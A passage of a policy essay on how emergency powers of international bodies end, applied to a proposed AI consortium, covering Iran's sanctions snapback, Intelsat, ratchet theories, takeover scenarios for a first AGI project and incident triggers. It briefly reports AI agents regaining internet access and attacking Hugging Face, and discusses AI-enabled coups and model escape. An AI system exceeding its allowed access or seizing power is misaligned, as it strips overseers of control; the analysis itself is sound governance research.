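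If a consortium's powers expired after a short time, its opponents could refuse to renew them without concessions. For example, if its authority to repair an infected power grid expired during an attack, a permanent member of the UN Security Council could threaten to veto the renewal, even if every country using the grid wanted the repairs to continue.

### Iran and the sanctions that came back

In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Resolution 2231 set an end date and deliberately used the reverse veto. Iran would get relief from six earlier sanctions resolutions, which would end for good on 18 October 2025 along with nearly all the remaining restrictions. Until then, any state still in the deal could complain to the Council that Iran was seriously breaking it. The Council would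 then have 30 days to adopt a resolution *continuing* the relief. If it failed to do so, the old sanctions would return automatically, a process known as snapback.

Under the snapback rule, the United States could restore UN sanctions on Iran by vetoing a resolution to continue sanctions relief. If restoring them had required a new resolution, Russia or China could have vetoed it.

President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, which put the United States' right to trigger snapback in doubt. In August 2020 the United States first tried to extend an arms embargo due to expire that October. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it, and the embargo later lapsed, as the peacekeepers' immunity had. After the vote, the United States tried to trigger snapback, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected this, and the Council took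 no action.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, when Iran had more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the 2015 nuclear deal allowed. On 19 September, only four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief. A week later, only four supported a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, three weeks before the option to restore them would have expired.

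Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the UN sanctions on Iran have returned. They argue that the Europeans had broken the nuclear deal themselves, including by not lifting some sanctions in 2023 as promised, and had not completed its dispute procedure. On 18 October 2025 the three governments declared that the resolution had expired as planned. The Europeans reply that they began the dispute procedure in January 2020, after Iran started breaking the limits. The resolution's text probably supports the Europeans' position, because it requires only a complaint by a participating state. Their opponents rely on the broader principle that a government cannot claim the benefits of a deal it has not kept. Governments disagree about which sanctions are legally binding, and no court is likely to settle the question.

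The end date may even have helped bring the sanctions back. The Europeans' right to trigger snapback would have expired in October, so they had to use it before then or lose it. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks and gave inspectors access, but the two sides did not agree. Since the restored sanctions have no end date, lifting them would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

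A charter might similarly require the consortium to leave a country's networks after an attack but let it return if a member complains that the danger persists. As the deadline for complaints approached, a cautious member might complain just to keep the option of returning. The charter would also have to specify who may complain, whether a member that has broken the rules keeps that right, and when the second period of access ends.

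### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his AI project, is a more encouraging precedent. The United States controlled it under temporary terms from 1964, promised to renegotiate them, and then accepted a much weaker position. This is a rare case of a dominant country keeping a promise to share control of an important technology, although it did not involve emergency powers.

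The United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that he also wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private system that would mainly serve rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries.

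European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc and signed interim agreements in August 1964, along with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which was estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent. New members would reduce everybody's share, but together they could receive no more than 17 per cent, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent.

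The other members had some protection, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. The United States therefore had to win over at least one European country. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some decisions, such as budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so Europe could delay those decisions but could not stop them if all three sided with the United States. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

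In return for these generous terms, the United States agreed to negotiate a permanent arrangement later. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position, so American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

Talks began in Washington in February 1969, just before Intelsat achieved global coverage. They stalled until Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970. Negotiators agreed on a text in May 1971, and countries began signing it that August. It took effect in February 1973, once two-thirds of the members had joined.

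| | Interim terms, from 1964 | Permanent terms, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 60.1 per cent at first, never below 50.5 | At most 40 per cent |
| Could the other members overrule the United States? | No | Yes, if all but three members of the governing board agreed |
| Manager of the system | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
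| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed, after a set procedure |

Intelsat's board could act with the support of all but three members, however many votes those three held. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could still block most decisions that divided its allies, but it could no longer block one that nearly everyone else wanted, and so it no longer had a reverse veto.

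The default rule does not explain this success. Under the 1964 agreement, the interim terms continued until the permanent ones took effect. Members missed the agreement's target of January 1970 by three years, without any change in the American position. The permanent agreement also needed the support of members holding two-thirds of the investment shares, which was impossible without the United States, so the United States could have rejected every draft and kept its majority.

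The United States had several reasons not to insist on keeping its early control of Intelsat. It had already used that control to choose a kind of satellite that served developing countries and the American military better than AT&T's design would have. After that, it cared less about controlling every decision. It had also promised to renegotiate, and breaking that promise would have undermined the goodwill it had founded Intelsat to win.

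Other countries also became more able to threaten to leave. France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build a communications satellite called Symphonie, and Canada launched its own domestic satellite in 1972. The United States still had a near-monopoly on launches because Europe had no reliable rocket for such satellites, and it agreed to launch Symphonie only if the two countries did not use it commercially. It could restrict its allies this way for several years, but it could not stop Europe from developing its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

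### Whether the same could happen with AI

MacAskill's charter copies the earlier version of Intelsat more closely than the later one. The proposed American share of 52 per cent is close to the minimum guaranteed by the 1964 agreement, which is also the source of the promise of "definitive arrangements". If the charter's interim terms continued by default, as Intelsat's did, the United States would again have to choose to give up its majority.

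It would have much less reason to do so if nobody could threaten to build a rival. Intelsat's members had promised to support a single system, but their governments could still develop satellites and rockets. MacAskill's ban on outside training would prevent the kind of technical progress that improved Europe's bargaining position. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if its lead in AI is growing.

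In another respect, America's allies would start from a stronger position than in 1964. The United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make the most advanced chips, whereas it did not depend on any ally for satellite technology. Chips wear out and become outdated, so this dependence could last for years. But it could disappear if the United States built its own industry, perhaps with the help of the project's AI. In that case, the allies would have the most bargaining power before the project succeeded, but the renegotiation would come afterward.

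Members would also depend on the consortium more than they did on Intelsat. If the 1971 talks had collapsed, governments might have lost money and some television coverage, but telephone cables still crossed the Atlantic. Nobody's survival depended on Intelsat, so the United States could give up control without feeling much less safe, and the other members could vote against it without fearing that their hospitals would lose power. Neither would be true of a consortium whose systems protected power grids from attack.

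Forethought argues that an AGI project should begin with interim rules because people will be able to design better ones later, with help from advanced AI. That is a sensible reason not to fix every rule at the start. But Forethought acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful project could decide whether to give power back. A country that expects to be weaker when the rules are revised would do better to insist on a lower American share from a fixed date than to accept a promise of future talks.

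## Why some emergency powers stay and others are withdrawn

The rule for ending each emergency power partly explains why governments have given up some and kept others. Three of the four powers below that would lapse unless renewed have mostly gone. Most of those that continued by default are still in force or lasted for many years.

| Power | If nobody decides anything | Who mainly bore the cost | Outcome |
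|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council laws for all states | Continues | Governments, and people their new laws targeted | Stayed, and the Council legislated again |
| Terrorism blacklists | Continue | Listed people | Stayed, with an independent reviewer |
| WHO's SARS warnings | Continue | China and Canada | States wrote most of the power into law |
| WHO's pandemic phases (swine flu) | Continue | Governments that bought unneeded vaccine | WHO dropped the phases but kept its emergency powers |
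| Eurozone bailouts with conditions | The fund continues, but the conditions end with the loan | Workers and pensioners in debtor states | States made the fund permanent |
| European Central Bank's bond-buying | Continues | Taxpayers in creditor states, who shared the risk | Stayed |
| Embargo on Iraq | Continues | Iraqi civilians | Lasted nearly 13 years |
| Peacekeepers' immunity | Lapses | Possible victims of crimes | Lapsed after two years |
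| US records searches (section 215) | Lapse | Phone users, mostly without knowing | Congress narrowed the power, which lapsed after 18 years |
| French state of emergency | Lapses | Suspects | Parliament made milder versions of four powers permanent |
| UK Coronavirus Act | Lapses | Nearly everyone | Mostly lapsed after two years |

But legislators are probably more willing to put an end date on a power they expect to give up, so the pattern may make end dates look more effective than they are. The default rule also can't explain why people fight to end one power and forget about another. Robert Higgs's explanation is that a crisis changes people's interests and beliefs. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that emergencies have this lasting effect. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks the outcome depends on which side can argue its case more credibly.

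### Higgs and what a crisis leaves behind

Higgs, an American economist, set out his theory in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US federal government grew. In his account, government expands rapidly when a crisis strikes and shrinks only partly when the danger passes. It then goes on growing from this higher level.

Higgs thinks governments in a crisis like to give orders because doing so lets them hide the cost of the response. A government that conscripts soldiers can pay them less than volunteers would demand, and the difference never appears in its budget. If a consortium had the right to enter power grids, a country would lose control over its own grid, and that loss wouldn't appear in any budget either.

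In an article for Econlib, Higgs writes that wartime powers survive in statutes, court rulings and official decisions. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Beliefs also change. Many Americans who had opposed big government in 1930 supported it after 15 years of depression and war, and in 1946 Congress committed the federal government to managing the economy in peacetime. In the Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking*, Higgs adds that formal changes in law and policy tend to become entrenched even when legislators make them hastily.

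Some lasting effects of emergency powers are harder to measure. The Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* describes how Americans who had served in wartime agencies took their new contacts and attitudes back to law offices and universities. Similarly, engineers might spend two years defending power grids for a consortium and then join the national regulators that decide whether the consortium should leave.

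Higgs's Econlib article includes these figures for government spending as a percentage of GDP:

| Country | 1913 | 1920 | 1960 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 27.0 | 32.4 |
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 26.2 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 31.0 | 64.1 |

British government spending doubled across the First World War, while spending in neutral Sweden barely moved. Yet by 1996 Sweden spent far more than Britain. The economist Bryan Caplan, who credited this counterexample to Tyler Cowen, was impressed by it because Sweden had got big government without fighting in either world war (Caplan 2014). Higgs complained in the same blog discussion that it had little to do with his actual claim. He has a point, since he also attributes the growth of government to industrialisation, urbanisation and the spread of democracy. Sweden shows that a government can become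 large without a war, but a war might still leave a government larger than it would otherwise have been.

Spending and staff numbers are also poor measures of power. According to the Independent Institute, the US federal government had 1.9 million employees in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024. The US population more than doubled over that time, so federal employees are now a smaller share of it, but few people would say the government has become less powerful. A consortium's systems could similarly run networks in dozens of countries on a modest budget.

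Higgs's theory fits the French case well. Officials grew used to the powers, and by 2020 a Senate committee wanted to keep them because it thought they had worked. The theory is less helpful on the peacekeepers' immunity or the Coronavirus Act. Higgs expects governments to give up only part of what they gained. That is compatible with almost any outcome except complete withdrawal, so the theory needs a way to predict which powers will remain.

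### Whether emergencies really work like a ratchet

In *Accommodating emergencies* (2003), the law professors Posner and Vermeule object that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism. A ratchet turns one way with a moderate push and can't turn back without breaking (Crooked Timber, 2010), but it isn't obvious what would have this effect in politics. If Congress can pass a law giving the president a power, it can usually pass another taking it away. Posner and Vermeule also think the theory implausibly assumes that the people who consent to these changes would keep granting powers without learning from earlier emergencies.

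Some scholars attribute the growth of presidential power mainly to long-term changes in technology and population. They add that people who worry about a ratchet overlook opposing trends, such as the growth of individual rights.

Courts sometimes end emergency powers too. In 1921 the US Supreme Court upheld rent control in Washington, where the First World War had caused a housing shortage. Congress later extended the law, and the owner of an apartment building challenged it. In 1924 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law that depends on an emergency may cease to operate when the emergency ends, even if Congress has declared that the emergency continues. Vermeule's *Holmes on emergencies* calls this "ex post sunsetting", meaning that judges supply an end date after the law has been passed.

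The court could not tell whether Washington's housing shortage was over, so it sent the case back for evidence, which many people could provide, including landlords, tenants and city officials. Judges who needed to know whether attackers were still inside a power grid might have to ask the consortium.

Posner and Vermeule, writing about the United States, found no mechanism that would make emergency powers outlast an emergency. The UN has such a mechanism in the reverse veto, which lets any permanent member of the Security Council block the repeal of powers the Council has granted. The permanent members rarely agree on major new powers, but they did so briefly after 11 September 2001. Once their interests diverged again, any one of them could keep those powers in force. An American president's veto of a resolution to end a national emergency can have the same effect.

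Kreuder-Sonnen gives two more reasons why powers stay. Executives often control the intelligence on which the case for an emergency rests, and courts hesitate to strike down something that may be essential. When Thomas Pringle, an Irish member of parliament, challenged the eurozone's permanent bailout fund in 2012, the EU's highest court approved the fund while the crisis was still going on. Even so, Kreuder-Sonnen thinks opponents can sometimes overcome the tendency for powers to last.

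A power that stays isn't necessarily excessive. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. In a reply to a critic, Posner and Vermeule argue that the 2001 attacks showed that better security could save thousands of lives rather than hundreds. Voters who then accepted more security may simply have reweighed its benefits and drawbacks.

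One way to tell whether a power has lasted because it proved useful or because it is hard to withdraw is to ask whether the same body would adopt it today if it didn't already exist. WHO's right to use unofficial reports of an outbreak would very probably pass this test. The embargo on Iraq would probably have failed it by the late 1990s, because Russia, China or France could have vetoed a new one.

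In *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule argue that judges should defer to the executive during emergencies. A hostile review in The American Conservative, *State of Emergency*, objects that they trust presidents to act like statesmen. Americans can at least vote a president's party out of office, but citizens of most countries would have no vote on who ran an AI consortium.

### Kreuder-Sonnen's proportionality theory

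Kreuder-Sonnen's book *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* tries to explain why organisations keep some powers and have to limit others. In his summary for E-International Relations, he argues that each side tries to persuade states and the public that a power is, or isn't, proportionate. They argue about three things:

- necessity, or whether the threat is serious and lasting enough to justify exceptional measures;
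- functionality, or whether the measures work;
- cost, especially harm to widely recognised rights of individuals.

Whether an emergency power's defenders or its critics win the argument depends mainly on whose claims are more credible given what people can see. Even a skilled speaker will struggle to defend a harsh measure once the threat appears to be over. An international organisation needs states to recognise its authority, so it has to make concessions if its critics win.

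He tests this on six cases, two each from the Security Council, WHO and the EU. When the Council legislated again in 2004, terrorism still looked like an urgent threat, and the new law mainly restricted the freedom of states. The argument over the blacklists was fiercest between 2006 and 2012. By then fear of terrorism had receded, and critics could point to named people who had lost their money without a hearing.

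The Council's laws also hurt individuals. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that the consequences were worst in smaller developing countries, where governments used the laws against domestic opponents. But those opponents could blame their own governments, so the harm weakened the Council's case less. A consortium might escape blame in the same way if a government used the consortium's systems to spy on critics.

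WHO could defend its new powers after SARS because the outbreak had ended within months. Swine flu turned out to be mild for most people, which made WHO's response look unnecessary. In the euro crisis, the European Central Bank's 2012 promise to buy bonds calmed the markets before the Bank had bought any under the programme. Both the programme and the permanent bailout fund survived.

The bailouts are the hardest of the six cases for the theory to explain. Their conditions cut public health care and restricted collective bargaining, and Kreuder-Sonnen himself counts these as interference with individual rights. Greek voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum in July 2015, but within weeks their government accepted another loan with strict conditions. Supporters of the theory could answer that fear of a eurozone collapse outweighed the harm. But the three criteria have no fixed weights,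 so it is easy to decide afterwards that whichever side won had the stronger argument.

*Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of the book by several scholars, may offer a better answer. In it, Koenig-Archibugi finds that eurozone governments did respond to public opinion, but mainly to that of their own voters. In early 2012, Germans opposed bailout payments by 61 per cent to 28. Greek pensioners couldn't vote in Germany, so the German government had little electoral reason to soften the terms for them. Harm to individuals seems to matter most when they can reach somebody with the power to stop it, as the blacklisted businessman Yassin Kadi did through the EU's courts.

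Heupel criticises Kreuder-Sonnen for paying too little attention to what organisations do besides argue. She studied the committee that monitors Resolution 1540, the Council's 2004 law on weapons. It works with respected organisations in the field and uses reporting forms that governments know from other treaties, so the new arrangement looks ordinary. It also gives possible critics a reason to keep quiet. Charities that help states control weapons gained access to governments, academics were invited to join its reviews, and the Council didn't punish states that ignored the law.

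A consortium could copy all of this. It might offer free security tools to poor countries and research access to universities, and describe its presence in a power grid as a routine audit. Its critics might then stop objecting without having changed their minds. Heupel also warns against overstating the Council's success, because states that accept one such law haven't accepted that the Council has a general right to legislate. But she thinks the Council now has a power it could use again when its permanent members agree.

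Vabulas (2020), reviewing the book in *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, suggests that some supposed ratchets may just be reforms made because the old procedures were inadequate. She also suspects that the theory may amount to the fairly obvious claim that small changes last and large ones don't. If so, an organisation could still gain a great deal of power through a series of small changes that each attracted little opposition.

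She also wonders whether the consent of powerful states matters more than any argument. The two Council cases are evidence against this, since the same powerful states supported both powers. The peacekeepers' immunity, though not one of the six cases, is also evidence against it, because the United States wanted to keep the immunity but couldn't get the votes.

Vabulas also asks about crises in which an organisation could have taken emergency powers but didn't. Kreuder-Sonnen's six cases include none of these. In a reply to critics in the same discussion, Kreuder-Sonnen and Jonathan White accept that some crises weaken international organisations, such as Europe's migration crisis and the first months of COVID-19. A catastrophe might therefore break up an AI consortium, for instance if its members withdrew their best engineers to protect their own networks.

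The embargo on Iraq doesn't fit the theory easily, because the United States and Britain could keep it in force even though its harm to civilians was obvious. Proportionality helps explain who wants a power to end, but the default rule determines how many must agree to end it.

### What would be different for an AI consortium

If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, an AI consortium would be unusually well placed to keep its powers. This is an inference from organisations that issued laws, blacklists, loans and advice but did not run the technical systems that kept a country's hospitals open.

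The consortium could justify staying by citing evidence that only it could interpret, whereas outsiders could check what WHO said about Ebola. It wouldn't have to lie, because its engineers might never be certain that the network was clean and could sincerely prefer to stay until they were.

It would be equally hard to judge whether the consortium's work was effective. If a year passed without an attack, the consortium could credit its own systems, while critics could say the attackers had given up. Removing the protection from some networks would help test this, but few governments would agree to expose their own.

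The harms would probably be less visible than those of the blacklists or the lockdowns. Kadi knew he couldn't use his bank account, but someone whose messages the consortium's systems had read might never find out. As with section 215, serious opposition might not develop until there was a leak.

The consortium's own systems might also have caused the emergency. Of the organisations Kreuder-Sonnen studied, only the EU had arguably contributed to its own crisis, through the design of the euro. A consortium that had caused the emergency would have a strong motive to blame an outside attacker. Like OpenAI in July 2026, it would also hold the records that could prove otherwise. If governments learned the truth, they might be much more willing to limit its powers than after a foreign attack, though they might still need its staff.

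Withdrawing the power could also expose a country to the next attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unprotected country has a 20 per cent chance each year of an attack costing $50 billion. If replacing the consortium's systems took three months, the chance of an attack in that time would be about 5.4 per cent and the expected loss $2.7 billion. If it took two years, the chance would be 36 per cent and the expected loss $18 billion. A government willing to pay $10 billion to be free of the consortium would end the consortium's access if replacement took three months, but not if it took two years. Neighbouring countries might also object to the withdrawal, because an attack could spread from an infected network to theirs.

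WHO's advantage over national health ministries didn't grow much during SARS, but a consortium's lead could grow throughout an emergency. If it started with 60 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and other owners lent it half of the rest, it would go from having 1.5 times as many chips as everyone else combined to having four times as many. It could use the extra chips to improve its AI, and it would learn how each country's networks worked. It would keep that knowledge even if states reclaimed the chips afterwards.

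Earlier organisations also depended on many people who could refuse to cooperate, such as the bank staff who enforced the blacklists. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, and that advanced AI could remove this limit by replacing these workers with systems loyal to one leader. The report mainly covers coups within a country. But if a consortium's AI replaced the local engineers who ran a power grid, the government might have no one left who could run the grid without that AI.

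### How the first AGI project could become a world government

All of this assumes that states still have a choice. In Forethought's note *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider a more extreme possibility, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. Forethought presents the note as work in progress. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The project can make its AI systems behave as intended, and its governing board has the final say over what they should do.
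2. AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project quickly develops superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence gives the project an overwhelming advantage over the rest of the world.
4. Nobody stops the project in time.
5. The project can therefore decide what happens next, including whether to give power back.

If the first premise is false because nobody can control the systems, the board doesn't govern the world, and the AI might. The premise also depends on the founders choosing to give the board final authority. MacAskill and Hadshar call this the most obvious approach, since somebody has to settle cases that the AI's written principles don't cover and decide when to change those principles. But founders could spread that authority more widely.

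The second premise depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can achieve without outsiders. A project that had to wait for new chips from an independent factory would progress more slowly and remain open to pressure. MacAskill and Hadshar think an explosion of this kind is fairly likely, but they admit nobody knows whether it would be large enough, and MacAskill has grown more doubtful about it.

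To illustrate the third premise, they suggest that a project with superintelligence might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very quickly and disarm other countries without bloodshed. Much of this is physical work. Even a superintelligence would need factories to build robots, and other governments could see many of those factories going up.

Whether anyone could stop the project depends on who runs it. A government can monitor a private company and take control of it by force. If one government runs the project, others could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until it shared its model weights. A consortium would be harder to stop from outside because it would combine the military power of several states, might include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential opponents.

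If all four premises hold, the project would return power only if it chose to. It might publish its models or give the weights to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

MacAskill and Hadshar also expect that countries outside the project might take drastic action if they saw a world government coming. They might steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. An emergency could make this more likely, because a country that watched the consortium enter its neighbours' power grids might not be able to tell a temporary repair from the start of a takeover.

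### When emergency powers would matter most

If the consortium had this kind of lead, it wouldn't need a legal grant of emergency power. It could enter a network without the government's consent, and an end date in its charter would bind it only as long as it chose to obey. But if its lead were small, states could let the grant expire without much risk. They could defend themselves with slightly worse tools, as Hugging Face did with an open model in July 2026.

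Legal powers would therefore matter most between these extremes, when the consortium is hard to dismiss because it is useful but still depends on its members. For example, it might be the only body able to repair a power grid within a month, but still need the grid's operator to connect its systems and governments to supply its chips and electricity. A court order or a vote against renewal could then force it to leave. Governments would still hesitate, because removing it would put them in greater danger for a time.

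The consortium might not stay in this middle position for long. Suppose states grant it access for three years and its lead becomes decisive after two. By the time the grant came up for renewal, they would no longer be strong enough to end it. A six-month limit would give them several chances to refuse renewal before the lead became decisive. If AI progress is slower, the middle position could last for decades, and the ordinary problems of habit, secrecy and vetoes would matter more than a sudden takeover.

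MacAskill and Hadshar think that a group of governments would be safer than one, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. This is a good reason to expect a group to protect against a takeover by a single member, provided that the others have enough votes and can see what the project is doing. But a group offers much less protection if its members agree with each other. In 2001 the Security Council's permanent members watched one another, but none had much reason to oppose the new counter-terrorism laws. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that China and Russia could adapt to these laws easily because they already had harsh campaigns of their own, while other countries bore more of the burden.

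Dividing access to computing power could protect members better than votes alone. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI developers share capabilities with several independent groups and disclose how they use their computing power. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider and avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks. If several members could run the consortium's best models on their own computers, any of them could check a claim that its grid was still infected, and could keep defending the grid after telling the consortium to leave.

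The drawback is that every additional copy of a powerful model gives thieves another target and the model another place to escape from, and governments would be creating a consortium largely to reduce those risks. They would also be under pressure to pool their computers again during an emergency, when the consortium could argue that it needed all of them to stop an attack.

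## Rules meant to keep a consortium's emergency powers temporary

Nobody has written a full set of rules for ending an AI consortium's emergency powers, but researchers and legislators have proposed rules for parts of the problem. Most were writing for national governments, so applying their ideas to a consortium is an inference. The order of the rules matters because a mistake in an early one makes the later ones harder to keep. For example, if a power begins too easily, members will have to vote repeatedly on ending it.

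### Drafting the powers before a crisis

A crisis may be the only chance to agree on binding international rules for AI, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London research institute Chatham House. In normal times the United States and China both want to lead, weaker countries mostly want access to the technology, and international bodies lack money and technical skill. A disaster could briefly make doing nothing worse than cooperating. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to have draft treaties ready.

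Their evidence comes mainly from three crises. In 2008, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already existed to respond. Governments then set up the Financial Stability Board and agreed on Basel III, a set of standards for how much capital banks must hold. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed, because no institution had the job of making them. COVID-19 was far worse than WannaCry, yet governments blamed each other and built little that lasted.

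These cases are good evidence for preparing early, but weaker evidence that a crisis leads to binding rules. The Financial Stability Board cannot give orders, and Basel III binds banks only after national regulators adopt it. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, after which states agreed on two treaties within five months. One required states to warn each other of accidents, and the other set out how they could ask for help. Neither gave an international body the right to enter a damaged reactor, whereas a consortium might want the right to enter power grids.

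The paper's model for a ready-made treaty is an American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigerators. The draft existed for years before governments agreed at Kigali in 2016 to phase the gases down. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI treaties to have a fixed core and separate modules, so that governments can choose the modules that fit the crisis. Drafters could leave the hardest questions, including enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until states approve the treaty.

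For a consortium, that last suggestion is risky. States would probably approve the treaty just after a disaster, when they were frightened and in a hurry, and it is a question of sovereignty who can end the consortium's access to a country's networks. Modules could also separate powers from their limits. Resolution 1373, for example, copied a treaty's main duties but left out parts that protected people. A safer draft would join each power to its limits, so that states had to accept both or neither.

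Who writes the draft also matters. Developing countries had little say in the financial rules made after 2008, although the crisis hurt them too. China is not among the nine founders in MacAskill's plan and is making its own preparations. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In a crisis, China would have little reason to accept a treaty that the nine founders had written without it.

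Officials may also be tempted to use a power because they already have it. The Cato Institute warned in October 2026 that fear of AI could make emergency powers seem normal before there was an emergency. It cited a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought this moderately or significantly likely. If voters were worried, an official might find it hard to explain why an available power had not been used.

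But a consortium could still take emergency powers that nobody had drafted in advance. Kreuder-Sonnen's cases show that organisations improvise in a crisis, and the World Health Organization's SARS warnings, for example, had no time limit. A draft with strict limits therefore looks safer than no draft. A draft that leaves the limits for later is probably worse than none, because it makes the powers quicker to adopt without limiting them.

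### Deciding when an emergency begins

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for an international trigger. The proposal uses eight questions about an incident, such as whether AI helped to cause it, how severe the harm is and whether containing it takes international coordination. The answers classify the incident as "escalate" (governments need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) or "discard".

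Three kinds of incident lead straight to "escalate", even if nobody has yet been harmed: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that states must report even a single case of smallpox. California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts the theft of weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, but a developer may notice the theft and never find out what the thief did with the weights.

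Gomez and colleagues tried their questions on ten incidents. They rated five "escalate", including a state-sponsored spying operation that used AI, two "alert", and three "discard", including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. This shows that people can apply the questions to real events. It is weaker evidence that the answers would be right in a crisis, because the same team wrote the questions, chose the incidents and had time to study them.

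A trigger also needs someone to recognize that its conditions have been met. OpenAI's agents regained access to the internet, which looks like a developer's loss of control, 12 days before OpenAI connected them to the attack on Hugging Face. Even a perfectly worded trigger might have had no effect during those 12 days.

Gomez and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that a trigger works only if people agree on what counts as an incident and somebody has the data to recognise one. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) also treats incident monitoring as the source of evidence for enforcing "red lines", or limits on unacceptable AI behaviour and uses. Sometimes no developer has the data. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* mentions state influence campaigns that left no sign in any developer's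 systems and were discovered only through intelligence work and journalism.

Reporting deadlines help only once someone has noticed the problem. Zhang and colleagues note that California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not know its agents were carrying out an attack, so it could not have met either deadline.

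A trigger can also fail because its conditions are always met. OpenAI estimates that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no clear beginning or end and occurs worldwide, so it would always meet a test based on international spread. Cyberattacks raise a similar problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted an average of four "nationally significant" attacks a week in the year to September 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. If each attack started an emergency, a consortium would have about 200 emergencies a year in Britain alone.

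Gomez and colleagues would borrow from banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses rise above a set tolerance. A consortium's emergency powers could likewise begin when attacks rose well above their usual level and end when they fell back. Using the same measure for both would stop the consortium from setting a stricter test for ending its powers than for starting them. But the usual level is hard to choose. If attacks grew every year, they might stay permanently above a level set in 2027. If members kept raising the level to match, they could come to treat a dangerous amount of hacking as normal.

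Cato wants American state governors' emergency powers to depend on objective findings that others can verify. It would not accept public anxiety or a company's unchecked internal warning as grounds for using them. One option is a finding by technical experts independent of the company whose system was involved.

This conflicts with the early triggers that Gomez and colleagues want, because the first sign of trouble may well be a company's internal warning. A charter could reduce the conflict by letting weak evidence justify only mild measures. For example, an internal warning might oblige the consortium to share what it knew, but only an independent finding would let it enter anyone's network.

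But if the consortium has a monopoly on frontier AI, there may be few outsiders who can make that finding. National AI safety institutes are the best candidates, and Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give them formal roles in a crisis. The institutes would need access to the consortium's models and records beforehand, because they would struggle to learn how a system worked once it was already attacking a power grid.

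### Limiting what the power covers

In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause for a cyber security bill that would create an emergency power to shut down data centres and AI systems in Britain. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the campaign group worked on the clause with Sobel. Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's designers, founded and runs ControlAI.

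Under the clause, Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, regulations could let a minister order a shutdown on reasonable grounds to believe that:

- an important network has suffered a security or operational failure;
- an AI system caused the failure or contributed to it;
- the failure poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe loss of life.

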